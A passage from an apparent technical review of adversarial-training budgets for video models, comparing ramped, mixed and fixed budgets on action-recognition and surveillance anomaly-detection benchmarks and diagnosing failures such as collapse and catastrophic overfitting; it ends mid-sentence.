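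Three other doubts remain. The main text doesn't give the number of epochs, so training with the ramp may have lasted longer than the fixed-budget runs. It also reports no repeated runs, so the fixed run at 12/255 could have been unlucky. Finally, Kinfu and Vidal tested these models only with PGD. A stronger attack such as AutoAttack would show whether gradient masking accounts for part of the ramp's lead.

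The model trained with the ramp also overfitted. The gap between training and validation accuracy kept growing as the budget rose, which Kinfu and Vidal take to mean that strong attacks generalise worse than weak ones. But the number of updates also grew, and longer training can widen the gap by itself. A fixed-budget run of the same length would help separate the two causes.

### Mixing budgets at random

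The random mixture gives a way to ask how much of the ramp's gain comes from its order. Before each batch, the trainer draws a budget from the set 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 (out of 255). The probability of drawing budget ε_i is proportional to the model's loss at that budget:

$$P(\varepsilon_i) = \frac{L(\varepsilon_i)}{\sum_j L(\varepsilon_j)}$$

With three budgets and losses of 1, 2 and 5, the probabilities would be 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%. Training therefore concentrates on the budgets with the highest loss. Measuring the loss at every budget is slow, so Kinfu and Vidal updated the probabilities only about every ten epochs.

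The mixture recovered much of the ramp's advantage over the fixed 12/255 budget. It gained 20 of the 27 points of clean accuracy and 5.2 of the 7.5 points of robust accuracy at 12/255. It also recovered between 69% and 78% of the gain at the other test budgets. So most of the benefit seems to come from including small budgets, whatever their order.

The remaining quarter or so might be due to the order, but the mixture also differs from the ramp in how often it uses each budget. Larger budgets normally produce higher losses, so the adaptive rule draws them more often, and the mixture's average budget was probably above 6/255. A mixture that draws all seven budgets equally often would be a better control. Kinfu and Vidal describe that version but don't report results for it.

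Ngnawé and colleagues had much less success with random budgets. They drew one budget per epoch, so the network could spend a whole early epoch training at a large budget. Drawing a new budget for each batch mixes small and large budgets within each epoch, which may be why the video network did better. The tasks and networks also differ, so this is only a guess.

### Lowering the budget instead

The falling schedule did worse than the rising one on every measure. Because the two schedules also finish at different budgets, this is not direct evidence that order matters. The falling schedule ends with ordinary training on unaltered clips, which can erase robustness learned earlier, so its low robust accuracy is unsurprising.

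Its clean accuracy is more informative. It reached only 47.8% on unaltered clips, against 92.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 61.1% for the ramp, even though a run that ends in ordinary training should do well on them. The large early budgets may have damaged the pretrained features so badly that the later, easier training didn't repair them. A fair test of the order would end both schedules with the same number of epochs at the same budget.

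### Why the generator results don't help

The highest robust accuracies in Kinfu and Vidal's paper come from a different defence, which puts a generator network in front of the classifier to remove perturbations. Training it with a rising budget gave 81.6% clean accuracy and 54.6% robust accuracy at a test budget of 12/255, far above any result in the tables here. However, the test attack targeted only the classifier, without accounting for the generator.

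Testing a defence with an attack that ignores it can be misleading, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *VideoPure*. They used 10-step attacks at 4/255 to test several defences that clean up a clip before classification. Randomly shuffling the frames gave one UCF-101 classifier 84.1% accuracy against PGD aimed at the classifier alone, but only 12.9% when the attack took the shuffling into account. The generator results therefore can't be used to choose a budget.

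### A second test of mixed budgets

Wang and colleagues re-ran Kinfu and Vidal's adaptive method while testing their own fast training method, VFAT-WS. They compared it with ordinary PGD training on three networks: a 3D ResNet-18, a "pre-activation" variant that applies normalisation before each convolution, and the Video Swin Transformer. All clips had frames of 112 × 112 pixels, and the training budget was 8/255.

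They tested only at 10/255 and above. Each table cell for the two training methods lists clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and accuracy under PGD, in that order, with both attacks at 10/255.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, ResNet-18 | 51.1 | 42.5 / 30.4 / 39.8 | 41.1 / 32.1 / 38.8 |
| UCF-101, pre-activation | 50.4 | 40.0 / 24.3 / 36.2 | 40.6 / 29.1 / 38.4 |
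| UCF-101, Video Swin | 59.9 | 40.2 / 27.1 / 43.7 | 42.4 / 27.0 / 42.2 |
| HMDB-51, ResNet-18 | 37.9 | 15.7 / 11.8 / 26.4 | 18.1 / 11.7 / 27.4 |
| HMDB-51, pre-activation | 37.1 | 15.4 / 11.6 / 27.3 | 15.2 / 11.4 / 27.5 |
| HMDB-51, Video Swin | 49.6 | 18.5 / 11.8 / 32.2 | 22.7 / 14.2 / 36.5 |

The adaptive method gave little consistent gain. Under AutoAttack, it was almost 5 points better on the pre-activation network with UCF-101, and between 0.2 points worse and 2.4 points better in the other five cases. The UCF-101 percentages are consistent with a test set of 910 clips. A set of that size has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of these differences could be noise.

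This experiment differs from the original. Wang and colleagues give 8/255 as the training budget for all their models and don't list the budgets that the adaptive method drew from. If the mixture stopped at 8/255, it lacked the larger budgets that Kinfu and Vidal included. Wang and colleagues also compare against a fixed 8/255, which worked reasonably well on UCF-101, rather than a fixed 12/255, which failed.

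Kinfu and Vidal found a gain of 5 points over a fixed 8/255 at a test budget of 12/255, but clean accuracy fell by almost 10 points. Wang and colleagues' gains on UCF-101 at 12/255 were 2.2, 4.7 and 0 points, with little change in clean accuracy. Mixed budgets don't reliably help a model that already trains well at a fixed budget.

### Accuracy that rises under attack

On HMDB-51, the 3D ResNet-18 trained with PGD was anomalously more accurate on clips attacked with PGD (26.4%) than on unaltered clips (15.7%). The same happens for all three networks, at every test budget, with each of the three existing methods (PGD training, the adaptive method and a defence called OUDefend). It doesn't happen with Wang and colleagues' own methods on this dataset.

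True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the PGD figures in these rows don't measure robustness. If the clean figure is right, the model's robust accuracy is at most 15.7%, and the PGD perturbations somehow raised its accuracy. AutoAttack gave 11.8%, which is within that limit.

But the clean accuracy of 15.7% may be the wrong figure. Wang and colleagues tried nine other video attacks on the same model, and six of them also gave accuracies above 15.7%. Accuracy was 27.2% under one of these, which covers a rectangle in each frame with adversarial noise. So many different attacks would be unlikely to help the network, so a mistake in measuring clean accuracy seems more likely. The clean and PGD percentages both fit a test set of 1,355 clips, so they are less likely to come from test sets of different sizes.

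The apparent drop in clean accuracy from 37.9% to 15.7% is therefore weak evidence that 8/255 is too large for HMDB-51. The comparison with Wang and colleagues' own methods is also doubtful, because the anomaly affects only the baselines.

The UCF-101 figures are more believable, but they also have problems. PGD-trained Video Swin scored higher under PGD at 10/255 (43.7%) than on unaltered clips (40.2%). For the 3D ResNet-18, raising the test budget from 10/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy by just 1.5 points under PGD, compared with 6 points under AutoAttack. The PGD attack evidently made poor use of the extra budget, perhaps because its steps were too small or too few. The AutoAttack figures are therefore the better basis for choosing a budget.

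VFAT-WS suggests that a budget of 8/255 doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy much. It uses a single-step attack, mixes fine detail between frames and between videos, and penalises differences between the network's outputs for weakly and strongly altered versions of a clip. Its batches also include clips with no adversarial perturbation. On UCF-101, Video Swin trained this way reached 61.7% clean accuracy, slightly more than with ordinary training, and 46.2% under AutoAttack at 10/255. The extra augmentation probably helps a network with such low starting accuracy, and the gain might be smaller for a well-pretrained one.

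### Other training budgets for action clips

Two earlier studies trained at 4/255. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (Lo and Patel, 2020) used the same type of network and the same dataset as Kinfu and Vidal. It also started from pretrained weights, with 40 frames of 112 × 112 pixels per clip and five PGD steps. *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (Lo, Valanarasu and Patel, 2020) used a smaller 3D ResNet-18 as a baseline for OUDefend.

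The table sets their PGD-trained models beside the others on UCF-101. The last column gives the attack and its budget.

| Study and network | Training budget | Clean, before and after | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Patel, ResNeXt-101 | 4/255 | 89.0 → 78.6 | 49.0 (PGD, 4/255) |
| Lo and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 76.9 → not reported | 33.9 (PGD, 4/255) |
| Kinfu and Vidal, ResNeXt-101 | 4/255 | 92.3 → 70.1 | 40.5 (PGD, 4/255) |
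| Kinfu and Vidal, ResNeXt-101 | 8/255 | 92.3 → 64.1 | 23.3 (PGD, 8/255) |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 51.1 → 42.5 | 30.4 (AutoAttack, 10/255) |

Lo and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 76.9% for their baseline, which was trained on unaltered clips. This figure therefore doesn't show that adversarial training at 4/255 left clean accuracy intact.

With the same budget and type of network, Lo and Patel lost about 10 points of clean accuracy, while Kinfu and Vidal lost 22. Their final clean accuracies differ by 8.5 points, more than Kinfu and Vidal lost by going from 4/255 to 8/255. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the test attack, so the difference must come from the training. Lo and Patel used a low learning rate of 0.0005 and divided it by ten halfway through, which may have helped.

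Lo and colleagues took their attack settings from Lo and Patel's paper and report a PGD step of 1/255, which is the best step for a budget of 4/255 under Kinfu and Vidal's rule. If Lo and Patel also used that step, their success shows that training with a near-optimal attack works well at 4/255, so Kinfu and Vidal's failure with the strongest attack at 8/255 isn't a general property of strong attacks.

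The same run is evidence against shrinking the budget just because a clip is large. A 40-frame clip of this size has ten times as many values as a 224 × 224 image, so the constant-l2 rule would reduce an ImageNet budget of 4/255 to about 1.3/255. Lo and Patel trained at three times that budget and still had 78.6% clean accuracy.

HMDB-51 was also harder than UCF-101 at 4/255. Lo and Patel don't report plain PGD training on HMDB-51, but their full method, which trains on unaltered clips, PGD attacks and rectangular patches together, reached 51.1% clean accuracy and 22.0% under PGD. An undefended network reached 65.1% clean accuracy. On UCF-101, the full method reached 74.2% clean accuracy and 44.6% under PGD. So a budget that works on UCF-101 may leave little robustness on a dataset where the network is less accurate to begin with.

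That method gives each type of input its own batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using statistics from the training data. Lo and Patel argue that unaltered and attacked clips have different statistics, so sharing these layers lowers accuracy. When they chose the layers by hand, the UCF-101 model had 83.7% clean accuracy and 46.4% under PGD, compared with 78.6% and 49.0% for plain PGD training. Separate layers might also help with mixed budgets, where unaltered and heavily attacked clips alternate, but none of these studies tested this.

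Budgets for testing fall in the same range. Jiang and colleagues used 4/255 on clips of 32 frames at 224 × 224. They attribute the shortage of adversarial training research on video partly to the computation it requires. *VCR-Bench* uses 8/255 with 20 steps for attacks with access to the network. Its ten defences all alter the input before classification, so it includes no adversarially trained models for comparison.

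None of these action-recognition studies reports a model trained at a fixed budget below 4/255. A 4/255 attack cuts an undefended network's accuracy to under 10% in the UCF-101 experiments of Kinfu and Vidal, Lo and Patel, and Jiang and colleagues, so smaller attacks may well be a threat too. Training at 1/255 and 2/255 would show how much clean accuracy a defender could keep by protecting only against these smaller attacks.

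Training runs needn't take long on a small network. Wang and colleagues report that PGD training on UCF-101 took 102 minutes for a 3D ResNet-18 and 372 minutes for Video Swin, using 48 GB graphics cards. At those speeds, training once at each budget of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 would take about 7 hours in total for the ResNet and 25 hours for Video Swin.

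## Choosing a budget for long surveillance video

Several of the action-recognition networks in the previous section trained successfully at 4/255, and some at 8/255. Nafez and colleagues found that their surveillance model, FrameShield, failed at 1/255, so they train it at 0.5/255 by default.

This is a problem for anyone defending against altered video files, because 1/255 is also the smallest change that an 8-bit file can store. But resizing the footage to 224 × 224 averages neighbouring pixels, which can shrink whole-level changes in the file before they reach the network.

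### The detector and its labels

FrameShield is built on X-CLIP, a network pretrained to match videos with text. It splits a video into 16-frame chunks and compares each chunk's features with those of two text prompts, "normal" and "anomaly". A softmax turns the two similarities into an anomaly score between 0 and 1.

The training labels apply only to whole videos, so Nafez and colleagues begin with ordinary training, using a loss that depends on the highest chunk score in each video. They then use this model to label the chunks of the anomalous training videos, counting a chunk as anomalous if its score is above 0.5. Some of these pseudo-labels are wrong. Chunks from normal videos are all normal, so they don't need pseudo-labels.

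To offset the errors, they add synthetic anomalies with exact labels. They make each one by taking a prominent region in a normal video, distorting it heavily and moving it along a curved path over the following frames.

The second stage is adversarial training on all of these chunks, using PGD-10 at 0.5/255. It lasts 40 epochs, using AdamW with a learning rate that starts at 0.000008 and falls on a cosine schedule. The whole pipeline takes about 30 hours on two RTX 4090s. The paper doesn't give the PGD step size.

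### Attacking every chunk

If the attack used the same loss as the first stage, its gradient would be

$$\nabla_x\, \ell\big(\max_i f(x_i),\, y\big) = \ell' \cdot \nabla_x f(x_j), \qquad j = \arg\max_i f(x_i)$$

where f(x_i) is the score of chunk i and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. The gradient is zero for every chunk except the highest-scoring one, so PGD would leave the rest of the video alone.

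A TAD video averages 1,075 frames, or about 67 chunks. In a normal video, the attack raises the highest chunk score, so the same chunk stays highest and all ten steps alter it. In an anomalous video, the attack lowers the highest score until another chunk overtakes it, so ten steps can alter at most ten chunks. An attacker who targets the chunk scores directly can alter all 67.

Nafez and colleagues compared the two attacks at 2/255 on a model that had only ordinary training. The attack through the highest score left AUROC between 45% and 51% on the anomalous videos of three datasets, while the attack on every chunk reduced it to 0.6% or less. Replacing the maximum with smoother ways of combining scores didn't make the first attack much stronger.

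The weaker attack also works poorly for training. The ShanghaiTech model trained with it kept a clean AUROC of 87.3% but reached only 37.1% under attack, compared with 87.1% when every chunk was attacked during training. FrameShield therefore sums a separate loss for each chunk. Each chunk's score depends only on its own 16 frames, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so PGD can attack every chunk at full strength.

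Both attacks have the same stated budget, but the weaker one hardly uses it. A sweep with that attack could make large budgets look safe simply because it leaves most of the training footage unaltered.

### Results at 0.5/255

The next table gives AUROC over the whole test set, in percent. UCF-Crime is a set of 1,900 surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of event. Nafez and colleagues used about half of them to save computation. All attacks use a budget of 0.5/255. A³ is an automated attack that reuses starting directions that worked before and uses less computation on videos that are hard to attack.

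| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean / PGD-1000 | FrameShield, clean | PGD-1000 | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | 97.4 / 5.4 | 89.5 | 87.1 | not run | not run |
| TAD | 93.4 / 7.4 | 85.1 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| UCF-Crime | 87.8 / 9.3 | 80.2 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| MSAD | 86.3 / 8.6 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 74.7 | 73.6 |

Adversarial training lowered clean AUROC by 7 to 8 points on each dataset and raised AUROC under PGD by about 68 to 82 points. Even a budget of 0.5/255 is enough to reverse an undefended model's ranking of frames almost completely.

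To adapt AutoAttack for a detector, Nafez and colleagues replaced its classification losses with the anomaly score and removed one loss that requires at least three classes. They left Square Attack, its gradient-free part, unchanged. The stronger of the two automated attacks lowered AUROC by 2.6 to 7.2 points more than PGD-1000 did. The robustness at this budget is therefore mostly genuine, although PGD overstates it somewhat. Two other attacks that only query the model were weaker than PGD, which is further evidence against severe gradient masking.

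The scores on anomalous videos alone are much lower. On those videos in TAD, clean AUROC is 50.9%, no better than guessing, and it falls to 30.0% under PGD. FrameShield's overall score on TAD therefore comes almost entirely from distinguishing anomalous videos from normal ones, not from locating the event within a video.

This stricter score depends heavily on the pseudo-labels. On ShanghaiTech, lowering the labeling threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the attacked AUROC on anomalous videos from 61.9% to 21.7%, while the overall attacked score rose from 87.1% to 89.3%. Anyone sweeping budgets with pseudo-labels should set the threshold first and report both scores.

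### The sweep on ShanghaiTech

To choose the budget, Nafez and colleagues trained FrameShield on ShanghaiTech with true labels for every frame. Wrong labels can destabilise adversarial training, and using true labels rules them out as the cause of a failure. The researchers attacked every trained model at 0.5/255, whatever its training budget.

| Training budget | All test videos: clean | Attacked | Anomalous videos only: clean | Attacked |
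|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1 | 2.1 | 83.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.3/255 | 96.2 | 82.8 | 75.3 | 60.6 |
| 0.5/255 | 95.4 | 90.1 | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| 1/255 | 68.1 | 26.1 | 69.7 | 15.4 |
| 2/255 | 63.4 | 23.9 | 65.3 | 12.9 |

Up to a training budget of 0.5/255, the model shows the usual trade-off, losing 2.7 points of clean AUROC and gaining 88 points under attack. At 1/255, both scores fall sharply. The test attack is the same in every row, so a stronger attack can't explain the drop in robustness. Training at 1/255 also covers every perturbation the test attack could use, yet the model resists them far less well than one trained at 0.3/255.

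The clean scores of 68.1% at 1/255 and 63.4% at 2/255 are well above the 50% expected from guessing, though Nafez and colleagues describe them as near random. The models are poor detectors, but they still get some information from the footage.

Raising the budget from 0.5/255 to 1/255 lowered clean AUROC by 27.3 points over all videos, but by only 1.9 points on anomalous videos. The overall score also compares anomalous frames with frames from normal videos, so almost all of the loss must come from those comparisons. The failed model could still rank frames within the anomalous videos about as well as before, but it could no longer separate them from normal videos. The larger budget may have destroyed cues such as scene or lighting that set whole videos apart, although the paper doesn't examine this.

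AUROC can't show whether the network had nearly stopped responding to its input, as in some of the failures described earlier. It depends only on the order of the scores, so scores of 0.501 and 0.502 count the same as 0.1 and 0.9. The training loss would show this, but the paper doesn't report it.

The sweep included no budgets between 0.5/255 and 1/255, so the limit could be anywhere in that range, and performance could fall gradually or suddenly. Runs at 0.6/255, 0.7/255 and 0.85/255 would locate the limit more closely.

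The paper reports five random seeds for its main results but none for the sweep. On TAD, the standard deviation across the five seeds was 0.7 points for clean AUROC and 1.4 points under attack. A 27-point drop is far outside that range, and the model at 2/255 failed in the same way. But the variation between successful runs is a poor guide to how often a run near the limit fails, so more runs at 1/255 would be worthwhile.

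Switching to a TRADES loss can also recover clean performance, without lowering the training budget. Nafez and colleagues tried this at 0.5/255 with pseudo-labels. On ShanghaiTech, it raised overall clean AUROC by 3.7 points and lowered the attacked score by 8.2. Going from 0.5/255 to 0.3/255 with true labels raised clean AUROC by only 0.8 points and lowered the attacked score by 7.3. On the anomalous videos, however, TRADES cut the attacked score from 61.9% to 32.7%, a much larger loss than the smaller budget caused. TRADES is reasonable only if flagging the right videos matters more than finding the event.

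### A ramp from 0.1 to 2.0

Nafez and colleagues took the ramp from Shaeiri and colleagues, whose ramps worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. They raised the training budget linearly from 0.1/255 to 2.0/255 and compared the resulting model with the default one. Both models used pseudo-labels. Each cell gives clean AUROC, then AUROC under PGD.

| Dataset | All videos: fixed 0.5/255 | Ramp | Anomalous videos only: fixed 0.5/255 | Ramp |
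|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | 85.1 / 77.2 | 86.2 / 73.0 | 50.9 / 30.0 | 51.3 / 31.7 |
| ShanghaiTech | 89.5 / 87.1 | 88.1 / 86.5 | 62.3 / 61.9 | 61.2 / 59.3 |
| MSAD | 78.9 / 76.2 | 79.4 / 75.9 | 64.4 / 60.2 | 65.1 / 59.3 |

They conclude that the ramp brings no significant improvement, which is a fair reading of these figures. Most differences are within about a point. The largest, a loss of 4.2 points under attack on TAD, is three times the standard deviation of the fixed-budget runs, so it probably isn't chance.

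The comparison nevertheless leaves out the main purpose of a ramp, which is to make a large budget workable. The ramp ended at 2/255. Training at a fixed 2/255 with true labels had collapsed to 63.4% clean AUROC, while the ramp reached 88.1% with less accurate labels. Training also collapsed at a fixed 1/255. The ramp's average budget was slightly higher, at 1.05/255, so a low average can't explain why it didn't collapse.

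The comparison lacks a control run at a fixed 2/255 with the same pseudo-labels, so it changes both the labels and the schedule. The pseudo-labels seem unlikely to be why the run succeeded, since at 0.5/255 clean AUROC was 5.9 points lower with them than with true labels. The synthetic anomalies might have helped, though. Nafez and colleagues have released their code, and at their stated training time the control would take little more than a day per dataset.

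There are also no tests above 0.5/255. The fixed model was trained at exactly the test budget, while the ramped model was trained at larger budgets for most of its epochs. Any advantage from the ramp would most likely appear at 1/255 or 2/255.

The attacks at 16/255 to 64/255 in the paper's appendix don't fill this gap. The text describes them as l-infinity attacks with matching training budgets, but the table's caption describes l2 attacks on one model trained at 0.5/255. The caption must be right, because the clean scores are the default model's and successful l-infinity training at 16/255 would contradict the sweep. An l2 budget of 64/255 limits the whole perturbation to a length of 0.25, while a 0.5/255 l-infinity attack on one chunk can reach a length of 3.0.

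The unreported step size is another reason for doubt. If it stayed at a quarter of the default budget, or 0.125/255, ten steps starting from zero perturbation could reach at most 1.25/255. In the last part of the ramp, the model would then have trained on weaker attacks than the stated budget implies.

### The learning rate during the ramp

The low learning rate late in training could instead explain why the ramp didn't collapse. The paper says the budget rose across epochs but doesn't state how many. The table below compares the budget and the learning rate, assuming the ramp spanned all 40 epochs and the cosine schedule lowered the learning rate to zero. The last column adds up the learning rate over the remaining epochs, as a rough measure of how much training was left.

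| Training budget | Epoch | Learning rate, share of its start | Share of total learning rate remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5/255 | 8.4 | 89% | 59% |
| 1/255 | 18.9 | 54% | 21% |
| 1.5/255 | 29.5 | 16% | 3% |
| 2/255 | 40 | 0% | 0% |

The model spent 21 of the 40 epochs at 1/255 or more, which is long enough for a collapse to show. But it made its largest weight changes before those epochs. AdamW rescales each gradient by its recent size, so the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move in each update. After the budget reached 1.5/255, the weights moved very little.

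One possible explanation for the result is the usual argument for a ramp, that small early budgets prepare the network for larger ones. Another is that the large budgets came too late to do much harm, in which case the model probably learned little from them. This second explanation also fits the weak result at 0.5/255, since the ramp would then amount to training mainly at modest budgets. Without the missing tests at larger budgets, we can't tell how much robustness the later epochs added.

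If the ramp finished before epoch 40, the budget reached 2/255 while the learning rate was still higher, and the fact that training didn't collapse would be stronger evidence that the ramp itself helped.

### Comparing the two video ramps

Kinfu and Vidal found a clear benefit from ramping the budget up to 12/255 on action clips, which seems to contradict the surveillance result. Much of the conflict comes from how the two groups made their comparisons. Kinfu and Vidal compared their ramp with fixed budgets up to 12/255 and tested it at budgets up to 15/255. Nafez and colleagues compared theirs only with the best fixed budget from their sweep and tested it at a quarter of the ramp's final budget.

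The next table shows the change in points from the fixed budget to the ramp for action and surveillance video, using ShanghaiTech for surveillance. The action figures are changes in accuracy and the surveillance figures are changes in AUROC, so only their direction is comparable.

| Fixed budget used for comparison | Action clips | Surveillance video |
|---|---|---|
| A small budget, tested at that budget | Clean −9.0, attacked +1.7 (4/255) | Clean −1.4, attacked −0.6 (0.5/255) |
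| The ramp's endpoint, tested at that budget | Clean +26.8, attacked +7.5 (12/255) | No such test |

The action ramp wasn't impressive against a small fixed budget either. Its large advantage appears against the fixed 12/255 run, which had collapsed. There is no comparable surveillance result.

The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, ramping produced a usable model at a budget where fixed training had failed, but it offered little benefit to someone who needs protection only against small attacks. The action ramp also improved robustness at its final budget, but nobody has tested whether this holds for surveillance video.

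The learning-rate explanation could also apply to the action ramp, because Kinfu and Vidal don't describe how the learning rate changed while the budget rose. But it is less convincing there, because the model trained with their ramp beat even the one trained at a fixed 8/255 by 7.4 points when tested at 12/255. The ramped model evidently learned something from the larger attacks.

### Why training failed at such a small budget

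Fixed training failed at 1/255 on surveillance video but worked at 8/255 on action clips, and the comparison of ramps doesn't explain why. The two experiments differ in input size, pretraining, learning rate and task, and no run changes only one of these.

Input size, which Nafez and colleagues blame, is the weakest of the four explanations. Lo and Patel's action model, described in the previous section, trained well at 4/255, and a full perturbation of its input at that budget has about three times the l2 norm of a full 1/255 perturbation of a 16-frame chunk.

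Nafez and colleagues also compare two detectors that use language models to describe the footage. Under attack, Holmes-VAU, which processes 12 frames together, fell to 16.0% AUROC on ShanghaiTech, while LAVAD fell to 21.4%. They attribute the difference to Holmes-VAU's larger input. But the two also use different image encoders and language models, and neither was adversarially trained, so the comparison gives little evidence about which budgets are trainable.

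The task is a more plausible cause. A network that ignores its input has a loss of 4.62 on the 101 classes of UCF-101, so even modest robust accuracy is an improvement. In anomaly detection, most chunks are normal, and if 10% are anomalous, giving every chunk a score of 0.1 results in an average loss of only 0.33. Under a strong attack, a network whose scores vary between chunks can easily have a higher loss than that, so training may favor a nearly constant score. No experiment has tested this, but giving anomalous chunks more weight in the loss would be a simple first test.

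Pretraining probably also contributes. FrameShield's adversarial stage starts from a model already trained normally on the task, and a fixed budget applies at full strength from the first update. Ngnawé and colleagues started similarly at the full budget of 4/255 on photographs, and their network never recovered. They attribute such failures to a mismatch between the clean and adversarial losses near the pretrained weights. CLIP backbones, which are related to X-CLIP, did worst in their fixed-budget runs.

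That still doesn't explain a limit as low as 1/255. The Swin and ViT networks in the same study lost at most 14% of their clean accuracy at that budget. Kinfu and Vidal's network could be trained at 8/255, and it also started from ordinary pretrained weights, though these came from a large action dataset close to its final task.

The learning rate and the amount of training may explain part of the difference. Forty epochs on the 238 ShanghaiTech training videos amount to 9,520 passes through a video, about as many as one epoch on the 9,537 training clips of UCF-101. Each surveillance video contains many chunks, but they come from the same camera and often look alike. If a larger budget delays learning, as it did in the experiments on photographs, a run this short with such a low learning rate may end before the model recovers.

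A learning rate that is too high could cause the collapse instead. The fixed run started at 1/255 with the full learning rate, while the ramp reached 1/255 at roughly half that rate, if the ramp lasted 40 epochs. The two possibilities call for opposite changes, so it makes sense to repeat the fixed 1/255 run at a higher and a lower learning rate before concluding that the budget caused the collapse.

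Step size also belongs on the list, because it mattered so much in Kinfu and Vidal's experiments. If FrameShield's step size changed along with its training budget, the sweep may have varied both the size of the allowed perturbation and how well the attack searched within it.

The pretraining explanation is also easy to test by training at 1/255 from the finished 0.5/255 model instead of the non-robust one. Shaeiri and colleagues had more success with this kind of warm start than with a ramp on CIFAR-10, but Nafez and colleagues tried only the ramp. If the warm start worked at the same learning rate and step size, it would show that 1/255 is feasible for this input size and task, and that the abrupt start probably caused the earlier failure.

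## Diagnosing a failed run and testing a ramp fairly

An action model trained at 12/255 and a surveillance model trained at 1/255 can both score poorly, but their scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause. At least five problems can appear as the training budget rises, and a ramp mainly helps with one of them, collapse. The table assumes that every model faces the same test attacks.

| Problem | Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
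|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy trade-off | Clean accuracy falls while robust accuracy at the target rises | Training discards useful features that attacks can exploit | Compare a smaller training budget at the same test budget |
| Collapse | Both accuracies fall, and the adversarial training loss stays near the level for guessing | The optimiser makes no progress at this budget | Lower the learning rate, then try a warm start or ramp |
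| Catastrophic overfitting | Multi-step robustness vanishes while single-step robustness and, usually, clean accuracy stay high | A single-step training attack | Run PGD-10 on held-out clips after every epoch |
| Robust overfitting | Robust accuracy keeps rising on training clips but stalls or falls on new ones | Too many epochs for the amount of data | Compare checkpoints at one fixed test budget |
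| Gradient masking | A stronger attack removes the robustness | Gradients that mislead the usual attack | Try more steps, smaller steps and a gradient-free attack |

### Telling the problems apart

A run that trades clean accuracy for robustness has not failed. Addepalli and colleagues' standard training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness at 16/255, and whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the attacks the defender expects.

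To recognise a collapse, compare the training loss with the loss from guessing, which is about 4.6 on UCF-101. For a detector with equal numbers of normal and anomalous examples, the figure is ln 2, about 0.69. With unequal numbers, the best constant score has a lower loss:

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Here p is the share of anomalous examples. At p = 10% the result is 0.33, so a training loss of 0.4 would be worse than the loss from a constant score, although it is well below 0.69.

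Accuracy can also reveal that a network predicts the same class for every input. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tried ten settings of an existing training method on PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images. Six of the models had 18.64% accuracy both with and without an attack, as would happen if a network always predicted the most common class.

A flat loss in the first few epochs isn't enough to diagnose collapse, given the long delays in Ngnawé and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

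Robust overfitting develops over many epochs and can also affect models trained with PGD. A ramp can hide it because robust accuracy on the training batches tends to fall as the training attack gets stronger, which makes the gap between training and held-out clips look smaller. Attacking a fixed sample of training clips and a fixed sample of held-out clips at the same budget throughout training avoids this problem. UCF-101 contains several clips from the same source video, so the held-out clips should come from different source videos than the training clips.

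An evaluation with only one attack can miss gradient masking. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues tested a model trained with N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds extra random noise. The model had 18.8% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. Even several attacks may not be enough, as the false robustness at a budget of 0.5 on MNIST showed.

### How catastrophic overfitting happens

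Single-step training is appealing on video because each update takes two forward-backward passes per clip, compared with eleven for PGD-10. An epoch on the 9,537 training clips of UCF-101 therefore takes 19,074 passes with a single step and 104,907 with PGD-10.

Teymourian and colleagues found that early in training, the loss is almost linear along the attack direction, so one full-size step finds nearly as damaging a perturbation as PGD does.

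The trouble comes from the fixed length of the step. Training evaluates the loss only at the end of each step, so it can lower the loss there while leaving it high in between. Suppose that moving a distance t along the attack direction, in units of 1/255, gives a loss of

$$L(t) = 1 + 0.3t - 0.0375t^2$$

A single step of 8 gives a loss of 1, the same as for the unaltered clip, because it skips the smaller perturbations that raise the loss. PGD with steps of 2 stops at t = 4, where the loss is 1.6.

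Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting and found it in a CIFAR-10 model trained with single-step attacks of 8/255. The model's accuracy under single-step attacks was 38% at 3/255 but 91% at 5/255. Its accuracy under PGD was below 0.2% at both budgets. Accuracy that rises with the size of the attack is therefore a useful warning sign.

The problem starts with a few training examples. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before robustness disappears, some perturbations meant to raise the loss already lower it. Teymourian and colleagues argue that training on such examples distorts the loss further, which makes more steps overshoot. Eventually the attack does almost nothing, and the network is in effect training on unaltered images.

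In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked the change by saving a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the single-step and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer pointed towards the damaging perturbations.

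Pan also examined why training doesn't recover. A running average of the weights was still robust after the current weights had failed, so he measured loss and robustness along a straight line from the average to the current weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole line, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The loss therefore does almost nothing to push gradient descent back toward the robust weights.

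*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes catastrophic overfitting to the restricted directions of single-step attacks. In its experiments, limiting the size of the weights helped only partly, and the overfitting could return at any point in training.

### Single-step training at 16/255

Larger budgets make this failure more likely. Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with four single-step methods that try to prevent it:

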